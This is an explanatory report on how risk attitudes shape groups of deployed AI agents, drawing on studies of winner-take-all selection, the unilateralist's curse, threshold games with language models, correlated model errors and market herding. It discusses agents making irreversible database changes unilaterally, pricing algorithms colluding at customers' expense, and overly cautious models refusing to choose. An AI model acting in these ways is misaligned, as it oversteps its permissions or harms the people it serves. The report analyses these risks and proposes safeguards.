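The argument for boldness seems strongest when only the winner of each contest leaves copies. Dekel and Scotchmer tested this argument in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (1999), using a model of inherited behaviour. A very large population splits at random into equal-sized groups. Each member draws a score from its inherited lottery, and the highest scorer's offspring replace the whole group.

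In groups of two, boldness may or may not spread. Each of these three lotteries has an average score of 1:

- The safe lottery always scores 1.
- The steady gamble scores 1.5 with probability ⅔ and 0 otherwise.
- The long shot scores 2.5 with probability ⅓ and 0.25 otherwise.

The steady gamble beats the safe lottery two times in three, the safe lottery beats the long shot two times in three, and the long shot beats the steady gamble five times in nine. A population of three sevenths steady gamble, three sevenths long shot and one seventh safe lottery would keep those proportions, but Dekel and Scotchmer didn't check whether it would return to them after a disturbance.

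Bold players do better in larger groups. When players of the safe lottery compete with long-shot players in groups of five or more, at least one long shot is likely enough to succeed that the long-shot players win more than their share, however many of them there are. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups, selection favours the lottery with the best chance of very high scores, even if its average is lower.

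They expected the effect to be even stronger when the whole population competes in one contest, but found it weaker. Suppose one lottery scores 1 or 2 and another scores 0 or 2, each at even odds. The first is never worse, but in a huge contest the winner almost always scores 2, which both lotteries produce equally often. Each lottery therefore dominates the population about half the time. The bolder lottery reliably takes over in such a contest if it can reach scores that the safer one can't.

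A company that keeps the better of two agents after each trial is running two-agent contests, which can favour a cautious agent. A company that copies the best of a thousand selects for rare, very high scores. These results apply to contests in which agents give up nothing to enter. According to a study by Karl Wärneryd that Dekel and Scotchmer cite, many risk attitudes can survive when contestants lose what they spend, and if only one survives, it is the one closest to neutral.

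### Conditions that favour caution or boldness

Caution did well in the betting example because each bettor could only bet the money it had left from earlier rounds. If a company gives both bettors a fresh dollar every round and collects whatever they have at the end of it, gains add up instead of multiplying. With the same coin tosses, the neutral bettor is then ahead after 20 rounds 87% of the time, compared with 13% before. Most agents that buy or sell for a company are in this position, since the size of the next order doesn't depend on what the agent saved on the last one.

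Sharing has a similar effect. If 1,000 agents make separate bets and the company divides the total equally among them after each round, nearly half of them lose each round, but the total grows by about 20%. Staking everything then produces the fastest growth, but not if all the agents bet on the same event, because the company's whole budget then rises and falls like a single bettor's.

Caution therefore has the advantage when agents reinvest their own earnings, when their losses coincide, and when nobody rescues the ones that fail. Boldness has the advantage when a principal supplies fresh resources and absorbs many separate losses, or when only the top few results count. A company can create the last condition by accident if it hires the agent with the best record among the 200 bettors, which will almost certainly be one that stakes everything. If the company then lets that agent reinvest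 its winnings for another 20 rounds, it will most likely lose most of the money.

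## What mixed risk attitudes do to a deployment of many agents

A company may run dozens of agents at once, some cautious and some bold. The effect of this mix depends on the rule that turns the agents' individual choices into a shared result. The rule may let one agent act for all, require several to agree, or require every agent to contribute enough.

### When any one agent can act

Suppose 20 agents have access to a company's database, and any of them can make a change that nobody can undo. If each independently has a 1% chance of making it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If a bolder agent with a 30% chance replaces one of them, the figure rises to 42%. Making the other 19 perfectly cautious would only lower it to 30%.

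This problem can arise even when no agent is bold. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study agents that all want what is best for the group but estimate the value of an initiative with some error. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their example, p is about 16%, so with four agents the chance of a mistake is about 50%. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think that a few rabbits would do little harm.

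An agent can correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if it were the only one in favour of acting. In one version of the model, the true value and the agents' errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should then act if its estimate is above zero, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. So a risk-neutral agent should act more cautiously in a group than alone, while staying risk-neutral. To do this, it needs to know roughly how many others could act. If a single agent has a 1% chance of changing the database, each of 20 agents would need a chance of about 0.05% to keep the group's total chance at 1%.

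Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each agent acts alone less often, by just enough to cancel the curse. They concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it, as an essay in reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out. The case for the principle is strongest when the act is irreversible, because a group can correct other mistakes afterwards.

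### When several agents have to agree

If every agent has to approve, the most cautious one decides. Suppose each of 20 agents would independently approve a worthwhile change 95% of the time. All of them would approve it only 36% of the time, and if one of them approved only half the time, the figure would fall to 19%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since any one member can block a good initiative. Their examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council.

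To compare the rules, suppose the database change brings the company $80 if it works and nothing if it fails, while leaving the database alone is worth $40. These are the Stag Hunt payoffs, so a neutral agent acts if it puts the chance of success above 50%, the √x agent above 71%, and the x² agent above 25%. Each of five agents estimates that chance with an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

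The first number in each cell is the probability that the group acts when the true chance of success is 40%, which makes acting a mistake for a risk-neutral company. The second is the probability that the group acts when the true chance of success is 60%, which makes acting the right choice.

| Who has to approve | Five neutral agents | Four neutral, one √x | Four neutral, one x² |
|---|---|---|---|
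| any one agent | 58%, 100% | 50%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| a majority | 3%, 97% | 1%, 89% | 11%, 99% |
| all five | 0%, 42% | 0%, 7% | 0%, 50% |

Majority voting works best here because a single unusual agent rarely decides the outcome. But its advantage depends on the agents' errors being independent. If all five neutral agents had the same error, they would always vote alike, and the group would make the bad change 16% of the time under every rule.

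Averaging also limits the influence of any one agent, though less so in small groups. In the foraging pairs that Okada and colleagues studied, a bold partner made cautious agents attack much more often. In a group of ten, a bold agent would move the average only a fifth as far as in a pair.

### When the group has to reach a threshold

Some shared projects fail completely unless members contribute enough in total. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a game of this kind, which researchers first used to study climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others gave. If the pool reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose everything with probability p.

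An equal share is 20 units, so each player keeps a sure 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody gives anything, each has a 1 − p chance of keeping 40. A group of neutral agents should aim for the target if p is above 50%. The threshold is 29% for √x agents and 75% for x² agents.

A mixed group can avoid the loss if its cautious agents contribute more than its bolder ones. At a 40% risk, a neutral agent would contribute at most 16 units to prevent the loss, so six neutral agents can't reach the target of 120. The cautious √x agent would contribute up to 25.6. A group with three agents of each kind can reach the target if each cautious agent contributes 24 and each neutral agent 16, which leaves the neutral agents with 50% more than the cautious ones.

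Huynh and colleagues' models didn't behave like any of these agents. The team ran 3,950 games with one model from each of five developers. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five gave about 20 units each at every risk level above zero. By contrast, in the original experiment with people, groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%.

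Very strong risk aversion could explain the flat pattern. An agent with utility x^0.15, for example, would rather keep a sure 20 units than have a 90% chance of 40. But four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, where giving loses money and helps nobody. The table shows the average contribution per player, first with the standard prompt and then with one saying plainly that only the player's own payoff matters.

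| Model | Standard prompt, no risk | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna, when given the second prompt, went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually identify which strategy paid more on average, and their answers changed with the risk, but under the standard prompt their contributions hardly changed. Their choices on a price list of gambles would therefore have been a poor predictor of how they played.

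The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. In each of 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners that always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group. Across the three fixed-amount types, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For an agent that always chose the best reply, risk would have explained half.

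The models' responses to their partners were still far from ideal. They played perfectly in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the best strategy was the equal share they tended to give anyway. When the partners always gave 4, Grok wasted another 16 units on average after the pool was full. An agent that is still learning about its partners has reason to make some early contributions, but not to keep giving once the pool is full.

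A group that succeeds when all its agents run the same model can fail when one of them is replaced. Six Gemini players always reached the target, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen tended to give nothing in the last round, and the Gemini players had left no margin for that. Qwen skipped its last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, which suggests that it wasn't being bold. Groups of Claude or Grok players gave more than their share, so they could absorb the loss.

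Within a group, an agent that contributes less than the others always earns at least as much as they do. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied whichever model earned more, Qwen did best, and groups reached the target less often. In larger populations that mixed at random, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk.

These results come from a single game, run ten times per condition with smaller models, which were chosen because a company might deploy that kind in large numbers. Huynh and colleagues didn't give any agent a cautious or bold persona, so they didn't test mixed risk attitudes directly.

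### When the agents are too alike

Giving every agent the same attitude to risk could create another problem. If leading models are becoming risk-neutral, many agents may take the same gambles at the same time.

It is unclear how similar models are in their attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* found that they occupy a narrow part of the range that people show on the same tasks, but Buchanan and Foster found that degrees of risk aversion varied by developer. Mikaelson and colleagues raise the possibility that models are moving towards two extremes, with some persistently neutral and others so cautious that they refuse to choose. This is speculative, since only Claude Opus 5.5 is at the cautious extreme in their tests.

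The evidence that models make the same mistakes is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though some models may have seen some of the answers in training.

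Such correlations limit what a company gains from adding agents. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error of N agents is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding agents averages out their independent variation but not the variation they share. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a thousand would be equivalent to about 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%).

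In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how this could affect a financial market. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining part was more similar among more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement between models from the same developer.

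In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, similar behaviour helped when the agents had good information. The more language-model traders there were, the closer prices stayed to the true value. But when every agent read the same false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, adding more of these traders made prices less accurate. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline.

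Agents can make the same errors without copying one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for financial professionals. Real markets may also behave differently from simulated ones. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of the field, says many agents could plausibly hold the same position and sell at once, but finds no studies of how agents affect markets at scale.

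None of this work shows that a shared attitude to risk makes agents fail together. The errors are mostly mistaken beliefs, and the idea that these would lead agents to take dangerous positions is conjecture. The conjecture is reasonable for risk-neutral agents, since they accept any gamble that looks good on average, however large.

Moderate caution wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. Suppose 100 agents can each accept a bet that wins $20 or loses $10 at even odds. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the bet at $3.88 and accepts. If the bets are independent, a company with the same utility function values all 100 together at $388. If they all depend on the same event, the company wins $2,000 or loses $1,000, and it would pay $931 to avoid the gamble. Each agent was as cautious as the company wanted, but none took the others' bets into account.

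### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but can't fit their actions together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders don't want, such as price-fixing. To see whether risk attitudes cause a failure or only worsen it, we can ask whether it would still happen if the agents had more moderate attitudes to risk.

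The unilateralist's curse is a form of miscoordination, because the agents all want the same thing. Risk attitudes worsen it but don't cause it. Five neutral agents already make the harmful database change 58% of the time, and one x² agent raises that to 97%. Other cases of miscoordination need no difference in boldness. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian rules. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

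Caution causes failure more directly in the Stag Hunt, where two agents with √x utility may give up a project that bolder agents would complete. This is close to miscoordination, though each agent cares about its own payoff rather than a shared one.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for both a war and a missed target in the threshold game. Risk attitude causes the conflict between two x² agents that can't find a settlement, since making one of them risk-neutral would allow a deal. In Chicken, risk attitude changes how often agents collide, but two √x agents still collide sometimes. Changing risk attitudes can't prevent a war caused by one side's inability to keep a promise, and risk attitude probably doesn't explain Qwen's missed payments.

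When sellers can collude, caution could be a greater worry than boldness, the reverse of the usual case. Hammond and colleagues report that German petrol stations' profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Suppose a seller earns a sure $60 by keeping its price high. Undercutting its rival earns $110 if the rival is slow to react and $20 if it starts a price war, at even odds. A neutral agent undercuts, because undercutting earns $65 on average. The √x agent values undercutting at $56, so it keeps the price high. Caution supports collusion in this example, at the customers' expense, but there is no evidence yet that it does so among real agents.

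### Measures and their costs

**Testing mixed groups.** Huynh and colleagues recommend testing agents with partners unlike themselves, and Hammond and colleagues make a similar proposal. The Gemini players' perfect record with their own copies shows why. Thorough testing is hard because there are so many combinations. Nine models form 45 pairs, counting pairs of the same model, and giving each model three personas raises that to 378. Even without personas, nine models can form 3,003 groups of six, counting groups that repeat a model. Rare acts are also hard to catch. If an agent does something 1% of the time, it takes about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Scripted partners are an easier way to find some weaknesses, such as contributing to a pool that is already full.

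**Joint approval** suits irreversible acts best, since a delay usually does less harm than a permanent mistake. A majority vote avoids most of the vetoes that a unanimous rule would allow. If the approvers are copies of one model, they give much less protection than one would expect from the number of votes. Different models may help, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that varying the models doesn't prevent herding unless the agents also interact in separate environments. If every approver reads the same false report, they may all approve the same mistake, even if their models come from different developers.

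**Capping stakes** limits the damage from any one agent, but the cap has to cover the agents' combined exposure. A cap of $10 per agent would have allowed all 100 bets on the same event. A combined cap of $300 would have let only 30 agents bet, reducing the worst loss from $1,000 to $300 but also the average gain from $500 to $150.

Smaller stakes can also protect a cautious bargainer. Under the Nash solution, the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would get about $494 from 100 separate $10 deals with a risk-neutral opponent, compared with $218 from a single $1,000 deal. The opponent would get less if the deal were split, so it may insist on a single deal.

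**Recording each agent's risk attitude** would help an operator trace a failure to the instruction behind it. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simulated races to develop AI, switching a model from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Okada and colleagues warn that even a seemingly minor change to a persona could make an agent take excessive risks, whether or not anyone intended it.

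The record should include the exact prompt and how the agent behaved in tests, because a label such as "cautious" can mislead. Huynh and colleagues' sentence about the player's own payoff changed what most models did, even though it didn't mention risk. An auditor could use the record to find the one bold agent among 20, but other bargainers must not see it, because they could use it to find a cautious agent and offer it less.
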